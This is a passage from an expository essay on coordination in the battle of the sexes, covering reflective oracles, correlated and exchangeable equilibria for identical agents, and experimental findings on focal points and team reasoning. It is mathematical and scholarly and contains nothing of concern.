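- the oracle answers "Opera" to A with probability 2/3 and to B with probability 1/3.

These are the game's three Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their queries consistently, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it.

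The oracle therefore selects the equilibrium, as the shared list does in UDT1.1. Two agents with the same code and the same payoffs will meet at Opera under one oracle and at Football under another, and nothing in their own reasoning accounts for the difference. If A and B consulted different oracles, A could receive the answer "Opera" and B "Football", and the theorem wouldn't apply. We could consider only oracles whose equilibrium isn't worse for both players than some other equilibrium. This would rule out the third pattern but leave both Opera and Football.

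*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) addresses players who have to learn. It uses reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies rich enough that players can take the other players' actual strategies into account from the start. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them with a series of guesses that eventually settle, though it may be unable to detect when they have. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know the game at first. But in the battle of the sexes, the players could converge to meeting at either place or to the mixed equilibrium, in which they usually miss each other.

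The choice of labels matters for these agents too. If A and B know only that they can insist or yield, they can send the oracle the same query, and it must answer "insist" with the same probability for both. The only consistent probability is 2/3, as in Nash's symmetric equilibrium. Because the oracle answers each call independently, even when the queries are identical, the agents still fail to coordinate with probability 5/9. For the same reason, no such oracle could send both players to Opera on a random half of evenings and both to Football on the rest.

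## Correlated equilibrium, and shared reasoning as the signal

Unlike a reflective oracle, a coin that both players can see can link their choices. On heads they both go to Opera, and on tails they both go to Football. They always meet, and each expects 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/2, twice what copies can expect from tossing separate coins.

Such a coin makes the players' choices depend on each other, which Nash equilibrium doesn't allow. Correlated equilibrium, a wider concept that Aumann first proposed in 1974 and developed in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), does allow it. If two players reason alike, their reasoning might link their choices in place of the coin.

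### Suggestions that nobody wants to ignore

In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a suggested action from a combination drawn at random. Each player sees only their own suggestion but knows how likely every combination is. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from a suggestion while the other player follows theirs.

Let *P*(*j*, *k*) be the probability that chance suggests *j* to the first player and *k* to the second, and let *h*(*j*, *k*) be the first player's payoff. For every suggestion *j* and every alternative *q*, the first player's condition is

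Σ [*h*(*j*, *k*) − *h*(*q*, *k*)] × *P*(*j*, *k*) ≥ 0, summed over all *k*.

The second player has a corresponding condition. In the battle of the sexes, the two players' conditions together give four inequalities. OF denotes the outcome where A goes to Opera and B goes to Football, and the other outcomes are named the same way.

| Suggestion | The player follows it if |
|---|---|
| A: go to Opera | 2*P*(OO) ≥ *P*(OF) |
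| A: go to Football | *P*(FF) ≥ 2*P*(FO) |
| B: go to Opera | *P*(OO) ≥ 2*P*(FO) |
| B: go to Football | 2*P*(FF) ≥ *P*(OF) |

For the public coin, *P*(OO) and *P*(FF) are both 1/2 and the other two probabilities are zero, so all four inequalities hold strictly. Aumann uses this game and this coin as an example. A player who receives "Opera" knows that the other did too, and would lose by going anywhere else. Every Nash equilibrium also satisfies the inequalities. The mixed one satisfies all four with equality because it leaves both players indifferent.

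Players won't follow a coin toss against their own interests. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose a coin toss chose which player should defect while the other cooperated. If both obeyed, each would get 3 on average, more than if both cooperated. But the player told to cooperate would get nothing by obeying and 1 by defecting, so this isn't a correlated equilibrium.

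The two players' signals don't have to be the same, either. Aumann illustrates this with a version of Chicken, in which two players each insist or yield. Both get 6 if both yield and nothing if both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose one of the three outcomes in which somebody yields is drawn with equal probability, and each player is told only their own move. A player told to yield considers the other equally likely to yield or insist, and so expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from insisting. A player told to insist knows that the other will yield, and so gets 7 from insisting and 6 from yielding. Both therefore obey, and each expects 5 on average. The mixed Nash equilibrium gives each player 4⅔, and no lottery over the game's Nash equilibria gives both players 5. In the battle of the sexes, private suggestions can't improve on the public coin in this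 way, since the two payoffs never add up to more than 3.

### From shared beliefs to correlated equilibrium

Aumann's main result in 1987 was that rational players end up in a correlated equilibrium even if nobody makes any suggestions. He imagines a list of all possible states of the world, where each state specifies everything relevant, including what each player does. A player has some information about which state is the true one, and always knows their own action. The theorem has two assumptions:

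- the players share a common prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to the states before they receive any private information;
- in every state, each player chooses an action that maximises their expected payoff given what they know.

The probabilities of the players' actions then form a correlated equilibrium.

The first inequality in the table, 2*P*(OO) ≥ *P*(OF), comes from the situations in which A goes to Opera. In each, A must expect at least as much from Opera as from Football, so twice the probability that B is at Opera is at least the probability that B is at Football. Multiplying both sides by the situation's prior probability and summing over all these situations gives the inequality. The other three follow in the same way. The players need a common prior because A's inequalities and B's have to be about the same *P*.

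The inequalities in the table set a minimum on how often A and B meet. Adding the first and last shows that *P*(OF) is at most the probability of meeting. Adding the middle two shows that *P*(FO) is at most a quarter of that probability. The players therefore miss each other at most 5/4 times as often as they meet, so they meet at least 4/9 of the time. They meet exactly 4/9 of the time in the mixed Nash equilibrium, so no correlated equilibrium has them meet less often.

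The theorem doesn't determine which correlated equilibrium A and B will be in. Aumann also proves the converse, that every correlated equilibrium could arise from rational players with suitable information. Common knowledge of rationality is therefore compatible with always meeting at Opera, with following the public coin, and with missing each other five times in nine.

The common prior assumption is controversial (Hédoin 2016, *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*). Aumann defends it by arguing that people with different information may hold different probabilities, but that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for doing so. *Correlated-belief equilibrium* gives one reason to doubt the assumption, based on Feinberg's result that players have a common prior exactly when there is no bet against each other that they would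 all accept. Some of these bets are about what one player thinks another will do, and there may be no hard evidence to settle them, so the assumption is very demanding.

Without a common prior, the minimum of four in nine no longer holds. Suppose A is sure that B will yield, and B is sure that A will yield. Given these beliefs, it is rational for both to insist, so each expects 2 and gets nothing. Aumann calls equilibrium without a common prior subjective correlated equilibrium. He notes that in any two-player game without weakly dominated actions (actions that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse), both players can expect almost their highest possible payoff in such an equilibrium.

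Copies that run the same code, even if they have received the same information, have a common prior only if the code states its expectations in terms that mean the same for both. Suppose the code contains the line "expect the other player to yield". For A, this means that B will go to Opera, and for B, it means that A will go to Football. The shared line gives them conflicting beliefs about where the players will go, just as the shared rule "go to my favourite" sends them to different places.

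### Can reasoning replace the coin?

Aumann's theorem holds whether the players' information comes from signals in the outside world or from reasoning about how the other players reason. He thought the two sources were hard to separate and that the difference didn't matter much for his result. The difference matters here because two players in separate rooms with no coin have only their reasoning.

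Brandenburger and Friedenberg (2008), in *Intrinsic correlation in games*, separate the two sources. Correlation is extrinsic if it comes from outside signals, such as a coin. It is intrinsic if it comes from the players' own beliefs: what each expects the others to do, what each expects the others to expect, and so on. This sequence is called a hierarchy of beliefs. They impose two conditions on what a player may believe about the others, which Du (2012), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Higher Order Beliefs about Play*, summarises:

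- **Conditional independence.** Given the other players' hierarchies of beliefs, their actions are independent of one another.
- **Sufficiency.** Each of the other players' actions depends only on that player's own hierarchy.

Suppose a friend, C, wants to join A and B and believes they will be at the same place, but doesn't know which. C must then attribute the link between their choices to a link between their beliefs, not to a coin they both saw.

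However, Du points out that the two conditions rule nothing out when there are only two players. A has only B's action to predict, so A can't believe that different opponents' actions are linked. Du therefore uses a stricter test that also works for two players. He calls a correlated equilibrium intrinsic if a player always takes the same action when they have the same hierarchy of beliefs.

The public coin's pattern of play passes this test. Whether A goes to Opera or Football, A is certain that B will go there too, so A's beliefs differ between the two cases and can explain A's choices without any coin. The mixed Nash equilibrium fails the test because A expects B to go to Opera with probability 1/3 whichever place A chooses, and B's beliefs about A never change either. A's hierarchy is therefore the same every time, and something else, such as a private coin, must explain why A's choices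 differ.

Du proves that mixed Nash equilibria fail in this way in almost all two-player games. Most correlated equilibria pass, in the sense that most points of a polygon are not its corners. But in some games none passes. In matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch, the only correlated equilibrium is the mixed Nash equilibrium, which fails. Du also describes a result by Peysakhovich that if players may also toss private coins, every correlated equilibrium can arise from players who respond only to what they expect the others to do.

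So beliefs can in principle replace the coin, but this doesn't explain how A and B come to have matching beliefs. Du suggests an earlier interaction or an event that both players know about, and he warns that beliefs from pure introspection need not be consistent with each other. One player might conclude "we will meet at Opera" while the other concludes "we will meet at Football".

Exact copies can solve this problem if they follow one policy with fixed labels, because the same computation then produces both players' beliefs. Its conclusion, say "Opera", is the shared signal. Unlike a coin, the computation gives the same result every time, so A always gets 2 and B always gets 1. The figure of 3/2 is correct only for someone who doesn't yet know where the program sends the players, or which player they will be. In Aumann's model, too, probabilities describe the view of an outside observer,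 and the players don't have to randomise.

### How alike must the reasoning be?

Players who reason similarly but not identically can also use their own conclusions as signals, if those conclusions match often enough. Suppose each player's reasoning leads to Opera half the time and to Football half the time, and the two conclusions match with probability *s*. If A's reasoning leads to Football, A's expected payoff is *s* from going to Football and 2(1 − *s*) from going to Opera. A therefore follows the conclusion only if *s* is at least 2/3, and the same is true of B when B's reasoning leads to Opera.

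Each player expects a payoff of 1 at *s* = 2/3, rising to 3/2 as *s* approaches 1. Below 2/3, a player whose reasoning leads to the other's favourite does better to ignore it and choose their own. A stronger conflict of interest raises the threshold. If a meeting is worth *h* to the player whose favourite it is and *l* to the other, the threshold is *h*/(*h* + *l*), which is about 99% when *h* is 100 and *l* is 1.

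Giving the players more similar experience doesn't always bring their beliefs together. In *Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs*, Awaya and Krishna (2025) study agents who start with a common prior and repeatedly receive private signals about an unknown fact. They show that in the long run, the agents' beliefs can have more in common when the signals are independent than when they are correlated.

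The threshold of 2/3 depends on the assumption that A's conclusion is evidence about B, but A's decision to ignore that conclusion is not. Aumann makes the same assumption. In his model, players' information includes their own choice, so they seem able to infer the others' choices from their own. He replies that a player learns from the information that led to the choice, not from the choice itself.

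Spohn's dependency equilibria drop this assumption and let a player treat their own choice as evidence about the other's choice. The coin's pattern of play is then no longer an equilibrium if the players must produce it by reasoning alone. If A goes to Opera, B is there too and A gets 2, but if A goes to Football, A gets only 1. A would therefore rather choose Opera every time, expecting B to match, while B would rather choose Football every time for the same reason.

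The dependency equilibria described earlier are also correlated equilibria when the players meet at least four times in nine. But none of them gives each player a payoff above 1, so players who treat their choices as evidence in this way do worse than players who can both see the same coin toss.

### Clones who read the world in the same way

So far, the signal has been the name of a place. Players who can only insist or yield need a signal that leads one to insist and the other to yield. *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2014) determines which signals can do this for "clones", players who are independent instances of one decision-maker.

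Clones may base their actions on anything in the outside world, such as tomorrow's weather, except information that tells them apart, such as their names or a record of who did what on earlier evenings. They receive the same signal if both read the same forecast, but measurement errors may give them different signals if each makes a forecast with its own instruments. In either case, they take the same kind of measurement and respond to any given result in the same way.

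In mathematical terms, the world is in state *i* with probability λᵢ. In that state, each clone chooses among the actions with the same probabilities, listed in a column of numbers *x*ᵢ, and the clones choose independently. The table of probabilities for their joint actions is then

*W* = Σ λᵢ *x*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ, summed over all states *i*,

where *x*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ is the table that results when both players independently use *x*ᵢ. The clones' play is therefore a mixture of identical independent play. Stein and colleagues call a correlated equilibrium of this form an exchangeable equilibrium. They prove that clones who read signals identically, and who have no reason to deviate, can produce every exchangeable equilibrium and nothing else. (*Exchangeable* sometimes has a looser meaning. *Extreme Equilibria* (2026) applies the word to any correlated equilibrium that stays the same when the players trade places,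 including some that clones can't produce.)

With two actions, a simple test shows whether a table has this form. Let *p* be the probability that both clones take the first action, *r* the probability that both take the second, and *q* the probability of each of the two mismatches. If the clones take the first action with probability *x* in a given state, then:

- *p* is the average of *x*² over the states;
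- *r* is the average of (1 − *x*)²;
- *q* is the average of *x*(1 − *x*).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, *q*² can't exceed *pr*, so the table's determinant, *pr* − *q*², is never negative. Conversely, for two actions, any such table with a determinant of zero or more is a mixture of identical independent play. A more general version of the test, positive semidefiniteness, is conclusive for up to four actions. With five or more, some tables that clones can't produce also pass the test.

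Stein and colleagues illustrate the test with their own version of Chicken. Both players get 4 if both yield and nothing if both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players would like to alternate, each insisting alone half the time. This is a correlated equilibrium and gives each player 3 on average. Its table has *p* = *r* = 0 and *q* = 1/2, so its determinant is 0 × 0 − 1/2 × 1/2 = −1/4, and it fails the test.

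Clones can't alternate, because alternating requires that they never both insist and never both yield. The first condition holds only if the probability of insisting is zero in every state, and the second only if the probability of yielding is too. These probabilities can't both be zero, since each clone has to either insist or yield.

In this game, a correlated equilibrium that treats the players alike requires *q* to be at least as large as both *p* and *r*, while clones need *pr* to be at least *q*². Both conditions hold only if *p*, *q* and *r* are all 1/4. Each clone then chooses independently between the two actions with equal probability, for an expected payoff of 2.5. This is the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium, so a shared signal can't improve the clones' payoff.

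Stein and colleagues prove more generally that, with two actions per player, an exchangeable equilibrium is always a lottery over symmetric Nash equilibria. With more actions, clones can sometimes gain from a shared signal. In one of their games with three actions, the best symmetric Nash equilibrium gives each player 1, and the best symmetric correlated equilibrium gives each 3/2. Clones can get 17/16 each with a shared signal with two possible values. They usually take the second action after one value and the third after the other, but after either value they take the first action one time in eight.

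### The third Alice

Stein and colleagues also explain the result with an example. Two players each announce "My name is Alice" or "My name is Bob", and both win if their announcements differ. If the players are called Alice and Bob, and both know it, they should win easily. Two players both called Alice might still win if they know that only one of them has the middle name Roberta.

Now suppose we draw two players at random from a large conference of game theorists named Alice, and tell them nothing else about each other. They cannot be sure to give different answers. That would require every pair of Alices at the conference to differ, but there are only two possible answers, so at least two of any three Alices must give the same one. A small group can still do better than chance. If two of three Alices give one answer and the third gives the other, a random pair differs two times in three.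 This advantage shrinks towards zero as the conference grows, and the only equilibrium that works for a conference of any size is for each Alice to answer at random with equal probabilities.

The limit therefore applies to more than exact copies. It holds almost exactly whenever the players come from a large pool of people whom nobody can tell apart, even if each person reasons differently.

### No shared signal takes clones above 3/4

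In the battle of the sexes with self-referring labels, let *p* be the probability that both players insist, *r* the probability that both yield, and *q* the probability of each of the two meetings. A player who receives "insist" obeys if 2*q* ≥ *p*, and a player who receives "yield" obeys if *q* ≥ 2*r*. Fair alternation, with *q* = 1/2 and *p* = *r* = 0, satisfies both conditions and pays each player 3/2. But its probability table is the same as in Chicken, with a determinant of −1/4, so clones can't produce it.

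Under these conditions, the only equilibrium clones can reach is the mixed Nash equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 2/3. Since *p* is at most 2*q* and *r* is at most *q*/2, *pr* is at most *q*². The determinant test requires *pr* to be at least *q*². Both can be true only if *p* = 2*q* and *r* = *q*/2, which gives *p* = 4/9, *q* = 2/9 and *r* = 1/9.

Clones who stick to their rule even when they could gain by breaking it can do only a little better. Given any signal, both insist with the same probability *x*, independently of each other. The probability that A insists and B yields is therefore *x*(1 − *x*), which is at most 1/4. Averaging over signals can't raise it above 1/4, and the same limit applies to the probability that B insists and A yields. So they meet at most half the time, and each expects at most 2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 3/4. They can already earn this much by tossing separate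 fair coins, with no signal.

To exceed 3/4, the players need something that gives them different information. Stein and colleagues describe a pile of identical-looking sealed envelopes, each containing a suggested action. Each player privately opens one, and some mechanism prevents them from taking the same envelope. Suppose half the envelopes contain "insist" and half contain "yield".

| Envelopes in the pile | Chance of meeting if both obey | Each player's expected payoff |
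|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 10 | 5/9 | 5/6 |
| Very many | Close to 1/2 | Close to 3/4 |

With two envelopes, if one player gets "insist", the other must get "yield". As the pile grows, each player can infer less about the other's envelope from their own, and the payoff falls towards the clones' limit. The players also lose their reason to obey, because with six or more envelopes, a player who gets "yield" does better to insist. The mechanism breaks the symmetry for the players when it hands them different envelopes.

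A pair of entangled particles could replace the two envelopes. *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals* (Brandenburger and La Mura, 2011) compares ordinary signals with quantum ones for teams that can't communicate. If two particles are in a singlet state and each player measures one of them along the same direction, the results are always opposite. Two clones could therefore make the same measurement and follow the same rule, yet act differently. They would need a shared name for the direction of measurement, but not for the places.

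Exchanging random numbers exceeds the limit for a similar reason. After the exchange, "my number is higher" is true for one player and false for the other, so they no longer have the same information. The limit applies to outside signals that both players read the same way.

### The coin needs a name for a place

With fixed labels, the public coin has no such limit. Its table has probability 1/2 for each meeting and 0 for each mismatch, so its determinant is 1/2 × 1/2 − 0 = 1/4, and it passes the test. Both players go to Opera with probability 1 on heads and probability 0 on tails, so they play identically in each state.

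The same coin has the opposite effect if the players' shared rule uses self-referring labels.

| Shared rule | On heads | On tails | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads: Opera. Tails: Football. | Both go to Opera | Both go to Football | 3/2 |
| Heads: my favourite. Tails: the other's favourite. | They miss each other | They miss each other | 0 |

Both players get the same information when they see the coin land heads. To use it to meet, they need a rule that connects "heads" to one place, so they need a name for that place that they both understand. "Opera" would work, and so would "A's favourite" if both know which player is A. But if they know the places only as "mine" and "the other's", each name refers to a different place for each player, so they can't use even a perfectly reliable coin to choose where to meet.

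Stein and colleagues find the same dependence on names in the two penny games. In the matching game, clones can produce every correlated equilibrium that treats the players alike, including a lottery between "both heads" and "both tails". In the mismatching game, they can produce only the one in which each player flips a separate fair coin.

Players who can both name the places don't need the coin to meet, since they could always go to Opera. The coin makes the arrangement fair, which also removes their conflict over which rule to follow. A prefers "always Opera" and B prefers "always Football", but each expects 3/2 whether heads means Opera or Football. As with exchanged numbers, they still have to use the same rule, and copies can have that rule in their shared code. Two strangers watching the same coin would need some other reason to connect heads with the same place.

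## What people coordinate on, and why

Two strangers who watch the same coin toss might both match heads with Opera just because Opera comes first in the payoff table. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed how often people find such reasons, and in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he called the result a focal point. A focal point is an outcome that players expect each other to choose because it stands out, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

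### Shared knowledge as a signal

Schelling asked an informal sample of people to name heads or tails, trying to match a partner, and to say where they would go to meet somebody in New York if they had not arranged a place. Most said heads, and Grand Central Station was the most popular meeting place. He also considered a couple who lose each other in a department store. According to Sugden's *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Schelling thought both might go to the lost-and-found on a whim, or each might work out where they would have agreed to meet if they had discussed it beforehand. He thought finding each other could take more imagination than logic, and that it depended on what the two knew about each other.

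Sugden also retells an example that the philosopher David Gauthier published in 1975. In 1910, A is travelling from Leicester to London, and B has agreed to meet the train that arrives at five past twelve. Two trains arrive then, at different stations, and it is too late to send a message. Neither player cares which station they meet at. But the Midland Railway runs more trains on this route than its rival and carries more passengers. Both players probably know this, so each can expect the other to choose the Midland train. This fact is already about one of the options, so the players don't need a separate rule to link it to a station, as they would with a coin toss.

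People with different backgrounds may find different focal points. Alaoui and colleagues imagine an American driver and a British driver approaching each other on a road, neither knowing the other's nationality. Both follow the rule "keep to the usual side", but the usual side is the right in America and the left in Britain, so they collide.

### What comes to mind, and what stands out

An option has primary salience if people pick it when they have no reason to match anybody, and secondary salience if people expect others to pick it. It has Schelling salience if it is the one picked out by a rule, such as "choose the odd one out", that would let the players succeed if they all followed it. An option can have Schelling salience even if nobody thinks of it first.

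A weak shared bias can be enough for secondary salience. Suppose 40% of people asked to pick a colour pick red, 30% blue and 30% green. The agreement rate, the probability that two independently drawn people give the same answer, is then 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34%, barely better than chance. But if everyone knows that red is the most common pick and chooses it for that reason, even if they prefer green, they always match.

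Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, confirmed Schelling's informal findings in controlled experiments with money at stake. They also developed a way to distinguish the kinds of salience. People first pick whatever they like from a set, which measures primary salience. They then earn money for guessing what somebody else picked, which measures secondary salience. If people who are trying to match choose an option that few others pick or guess, they have probably found a rule that singles it out.

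Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, used this method with students in San Diego. Each set of options contained two American presidents and one Chinese city. Some students picked and then guessed, others earned $5 if they matched a partner, and a third group had to find the option that differed from the rest. The students shuffled the options, which were on cards, so nobody could use the order as a clue. The table gives the share who chose the city in each task, and the agreement rate among those trying to match.

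| Options | Picking | Guessing | Matching | Finding the odd one out | Agreement rate when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 48% | 46% | 64% | 87% | 47% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 71% | 76% | 74% | 94% | 58% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 40% | 51% | 38% | 92% | 33% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 27% | 16% | 22% | 80% | 34% |

When the options were two obscure presidents and Tianjin, more students chose Tianjin when matching than when guessing, so many seem to have found the rule "choose the city". With Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, they matched no more often than chance, yet 92% could identify Shanghai as the odd one out when asked to. If they had used that rule to match, they would have agreed about 87% of the time.

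Shared culture can therefore get in the way of coordination. All the students had heard of Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, and each was famous enough to be a plausible choice. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that famous options lead people to think about what others will pick, even when that can't single out an option but a simple rule could.

People may also differ in which kind of salience they use. Gneezy and Rottenstreich describe an earlier study in which Dutch players saw Mannheim listed with four capital cities. Only 17% guessed that others would pick Mannheim, but 44% chose it when trying to match, presumably because it was the only city that wasn't a capital. English players saw Calais listed with four capitals, and 61% chose Paris. The lists were different, so the two countries can't be compared exactly. But if one player looks for the odd one out and the other looks for the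 most famous city, they will choose different cities.

### When each player prefers a different place

Schelling expected focal points to work in the battle of the sexes too. If Opera stands out, B gets 1 by going there and nothing by going to Football alone. Schelling thought rational players could "discipline" themselves to accept the smaller share, as long as meeting mattered much more to them than where they met.

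In one experiment from *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008), people imagined being matched with a University of Chicago student, and each player chose a Chicago skyscraper, according to the paper's web appendix. When the payoffs were equal, a prominent name led people to coordinate often. When each player earned slightly more at a different skyscraper, the name lost much of its effect.

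Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) report in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* that in the most extreme of these games, a payoff difference of only 2% reduced coordination below the 50% that players would achieve by tossing coins. The mixed equilibrium can't explain this, because players following it would coordinate almost exactly half the time with payoffs that close.

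Crawford and his co-authors explain the result with level-k theory, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. In their version, names matter only when the payoffs are tied. To see how such reasoning can do worse than chance, suppose that a meeting is worth *h* at a player's own favourite and *l* at the other's. A one-step player assumes that the other player, without thinking, goes to their own favourite with probability 0.6. Then:

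- yielding is worth 0.6*l*;
- insisting is worth 0.4*h*.

The one-step player yields unless *h* is more than 1.5 times *l*. A two-step player expects to face a one-step player, so they do the opposite of what that player would do. Two players therefore meet exactly when they take different numbers of steps. If a fraction *a* of people take one step and the rest take two, random pairs meet with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), which is never more than half. Neither kind of player uses the names of the places to decide.

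Paying people more doesn't seem to help them coordinate when their payoffs are unequal. Parravano and Poulsen varied the amount at stake in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (2015). Higher stakes led more players to coordinate on the prominent name when payoffs were equal, but coordination didn't vary with the stakes when payoffs were unequal. In the unequal games, it stayed close to the predictions of both the mixed equilibrium and the level-k model. This suggests that the failures aren't just due to carelessness.

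### Clues that survive a conflict of interest

Isoni and colleagues consider it too extreme to claim that clues only break ties. They cite an experiment by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden in which two players chose among three options with no prominent names. Matching on the first option paid the players 10 and 9, on the second 9 and 10, and on the third 9 and 9. Only the third option paid both players equally, and 69% chose it, even though the level-k model implies that nobody who thinks at all should choose it. But when the third option paid 9 and 8, only 5.6% chose it. The option was still unique, but both players would have earned more by matching on the first.

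Clues about the players themselves can also help, by giving them separate roles. In other experiments that Isoni and colleagues cite, people decided who should get the better payoff based on the players' genders or on which player the instructions described as moving first, although the order gave neither player any information about the other's choice.

In Isoni and colleagues' own experiment, two players faced each other across a grid on a screen, each with a home base. Two discs lay on it, and each player could claim one, both or neither. If they claimed different discs, each earned the value of their own, but if they both claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. When one disc was worth £11 to both players and the other £10, the game was essentially a battle of the sexes.

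If each disc lay closer to a different player, the obvious rule was "take the one nearer to me". This rule uses a self-referring label, but it works here because the players have to choose different discs. For comparison, Isoni and colleagues also used grids where both discs were equally far from both players. In a 2013 experiment with the same kind of grid, nearness had improved coordination even when the players' interests conflicted, though less than when they didn't.

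The 2019 experiment tested whether people would follow the clue more readily if they couldn't be sure there was a conflict. Some players knew only what the discs were worth to themselves. A player whose £11 disc was farther away couldn't tell whether the other player also preferred that disc or preferred the nearer one. Knowing their own values therefore couldn't help these players coordinate, and they would have done better to ignore them and take the nearer disc. But they seem to have found this hard, and coordinated no better than players who could see the conflict. Players who knew nobody's exact values benefited more from the clue, but still coordinated less well than players who knew they had no conflict.

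In the battle of the sexes, one player also gets less than the other wherever they meet. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separated this inequality from the conflict of interest. In its story, a couple must choose between two pizzerias. Neither of them prefers one to the other, but the wife enjoys pizza more than her husband does, so she gets more out of the evening wherever they meet. In the laboratory version, both discs were worth £13 to one player and £8 to the other. Conflict of interest was the main obstacle, and inequality alone didn't stop people from using a clue. This suggests that B could accept getting less than A at Opera if B wouldn't get more at Football.

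Letting the players talk may not remove the problem. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes Schelling's argument that negotiations with a fixed deadline end in a moment when the players must choose without communicating further. If they both know which outcome would stand out at that moment, they can expect it to stand out during the negotiations too.

### Is standing out a reason to choose something?

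In 1989 the philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued that salience alone gives a rational player no reason to act. Suppose Opera stands out. A and B each have a reason to go there if the other will. But A can't conclude that B will go just because Opera stands out, unless A already has some reason to expect B to choose what stands out. A can't get that reason from B's own reasoning, because B needs a reason to expect the same of A.

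The difficulty arises even when one outcome is better for both players. In an example from Sugden, two footballers on the same team must both move left or both move right for a pass to succeed. Their chance of scoring is 10% if both go left and 11% if both go right. The coach tells them both to go right. One player objects that going right is best only if his teammate does too, and that his teammate has no better reason to go right than he does. In experiments, nearly everyone chooses the better option in such games, but that choice is hard to justify with ordinary game theory.

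The footballer could try to avoid this circular reasoning by treating his teammate's two options as equally likely, which makes going right the better choice. But if that argument is sound, his teammate can use it too and will certainly go right, which contradicts the assumption that the options are equally likely.

Gilbert's objection is serious for strangers but weaker for exact copies, because each copy can infer the other's choice from its own.

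**Gauthier's rules.** Gauthier answered this kind of difficulty while keeping ordinary individual rationality. He linked games like the one with the trains to games in which one outcome is best for both players. To see the link, suppose each traveller chooses between two rules, "take the more prominent train" and "pick one at random", and a meeting is worth 5 to each. If both follow the first rule, they always meet and get 5 each. If either picks at random, they meet half the time and expect 2.5 each. Both now do best when both take the more prominent train, and neither ever expects less by taking it than by picking at random.

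However, this leaves out the rule "take the less prominent train", which would work equally well if both travellers followed it. They have no particular reason to think of that rule, but B in the battle of the sexes does if Opera is the prominent place. Both players would rather choose the prominent place, which gives A 2 and B 1, than toss fair coins, which gives each an expected payoff of 3/4. But B would do better still if both chose the less prominent place, so the players again disagree about which rule to follow.

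**Bacharach's frames.** The economist Michael Bacharach developed a more detailed account, called variable frame theory. A player's frame is the set of descriptions that come to mind, and players can follow only the rules that their frame lets them express. Suppose ten wooden blocks differ in ways that some people don't notice. Everyone sees that two of them are red, but only a fraction *v* of people notice that one of the others has an unusual grain. People who don't notice the grain pick a red block at random. Those who do notice have two possible rules:

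- If they also pick a red block at random, they match their partner with probability 1/2.
- If they pick the block with the unusual grain, they match only partners who also notice it, with probability *v*.

They should therefore use the grain only if *v* is above 1/2. The best clue is both rare among the options and easy to notice. Copies with the same input have the same frame, so they can use a feature that hardly anyone else would notice.

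This explains which rules people can find, but it doesn't give A and B a reason to agree on one in the battle of the sexes. With only two places, "the famous one" and "the other one" each pick out a single place. A and B would meet if they both followed the same description, but they disagree about which meeting place is better. If "my favourite" is also in both frames, it may be the first description that comes to mind, and they would go to different places if they both followed it.

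**Team reasoning.** Another answer is that each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?", and then does their part. Sugden traces the idea to David Hodgson's work in 1967. The footballers' team does best if both go right, so each goes right without first having to predict what the other will do. This requires both players to think of themselves as a team, and a player who doubts that the other does may have no reason to do their part. Bacharach extended the theory to players who are unsure whether the other thinks this way.

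Team reasoning resembles choosing one policy for both roles, and it leaves the same tie between Opera and Football. But a team can break the tie with a clue. Sugden quotes Schelling's premise that "some rule must be used if success is to exceed coincidence". If Opera stands out and the players have found no better clue, B can reason that the team needs a rule, that choosing the place that stands out is an available one, and that following it gives B a higher payoff than tossing coins would. Team reasoning fits the battle of the sexes best of the three answers, because it can give B a reason to accept the place B likes less.

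A conflict of interest may also make people less likely to think as a team. Isoni and colleagues cite a study by van Elten and Penczynski, which found that team reasoning was more common when the players' interests agreed, and step-by-step reasoning about the opponent was more common in the battle of the sexes. So players seem to use team reasoning less in the battle of the sexes, where the other two answers also help least.

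### Coordinating by introspection alone

If no place stands out, step-by-step reasoning can still help two players coordinate if they stop at different points. This idea underlies Alaoui and colleagues' finding that people coordinate better when they believe one of them thinks further ahead. Their model also explains where each player is likely to stop.

Each further step of thought takes more effort than the last. Its value is the most that the player could gain by changing their current plan. Suppose the payoffs are 2 and 1. If A plans to insist on Opera, the worst case is that B is going to Football, and A could gain 1 by discovering this and switching. If A plans to yield, the worst case is that B is going to Opera, and A could gain 2 by switching. Thinking further is therefore worth twice as much to a player who plans to yield as to one who plans to insist.

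Suppose A changes plan with every step, and the steps cost 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and so on. If A starts out planning to insist:

1. The first step costs 0.4 and is worth up to 1, so A takes it and now plans to yield.
2. The second costs 0.8 and is worth up to 2, so A takes it and plans to insist again.
3. The third costs 1.2 but is worth at most 1, so A stops and insists.

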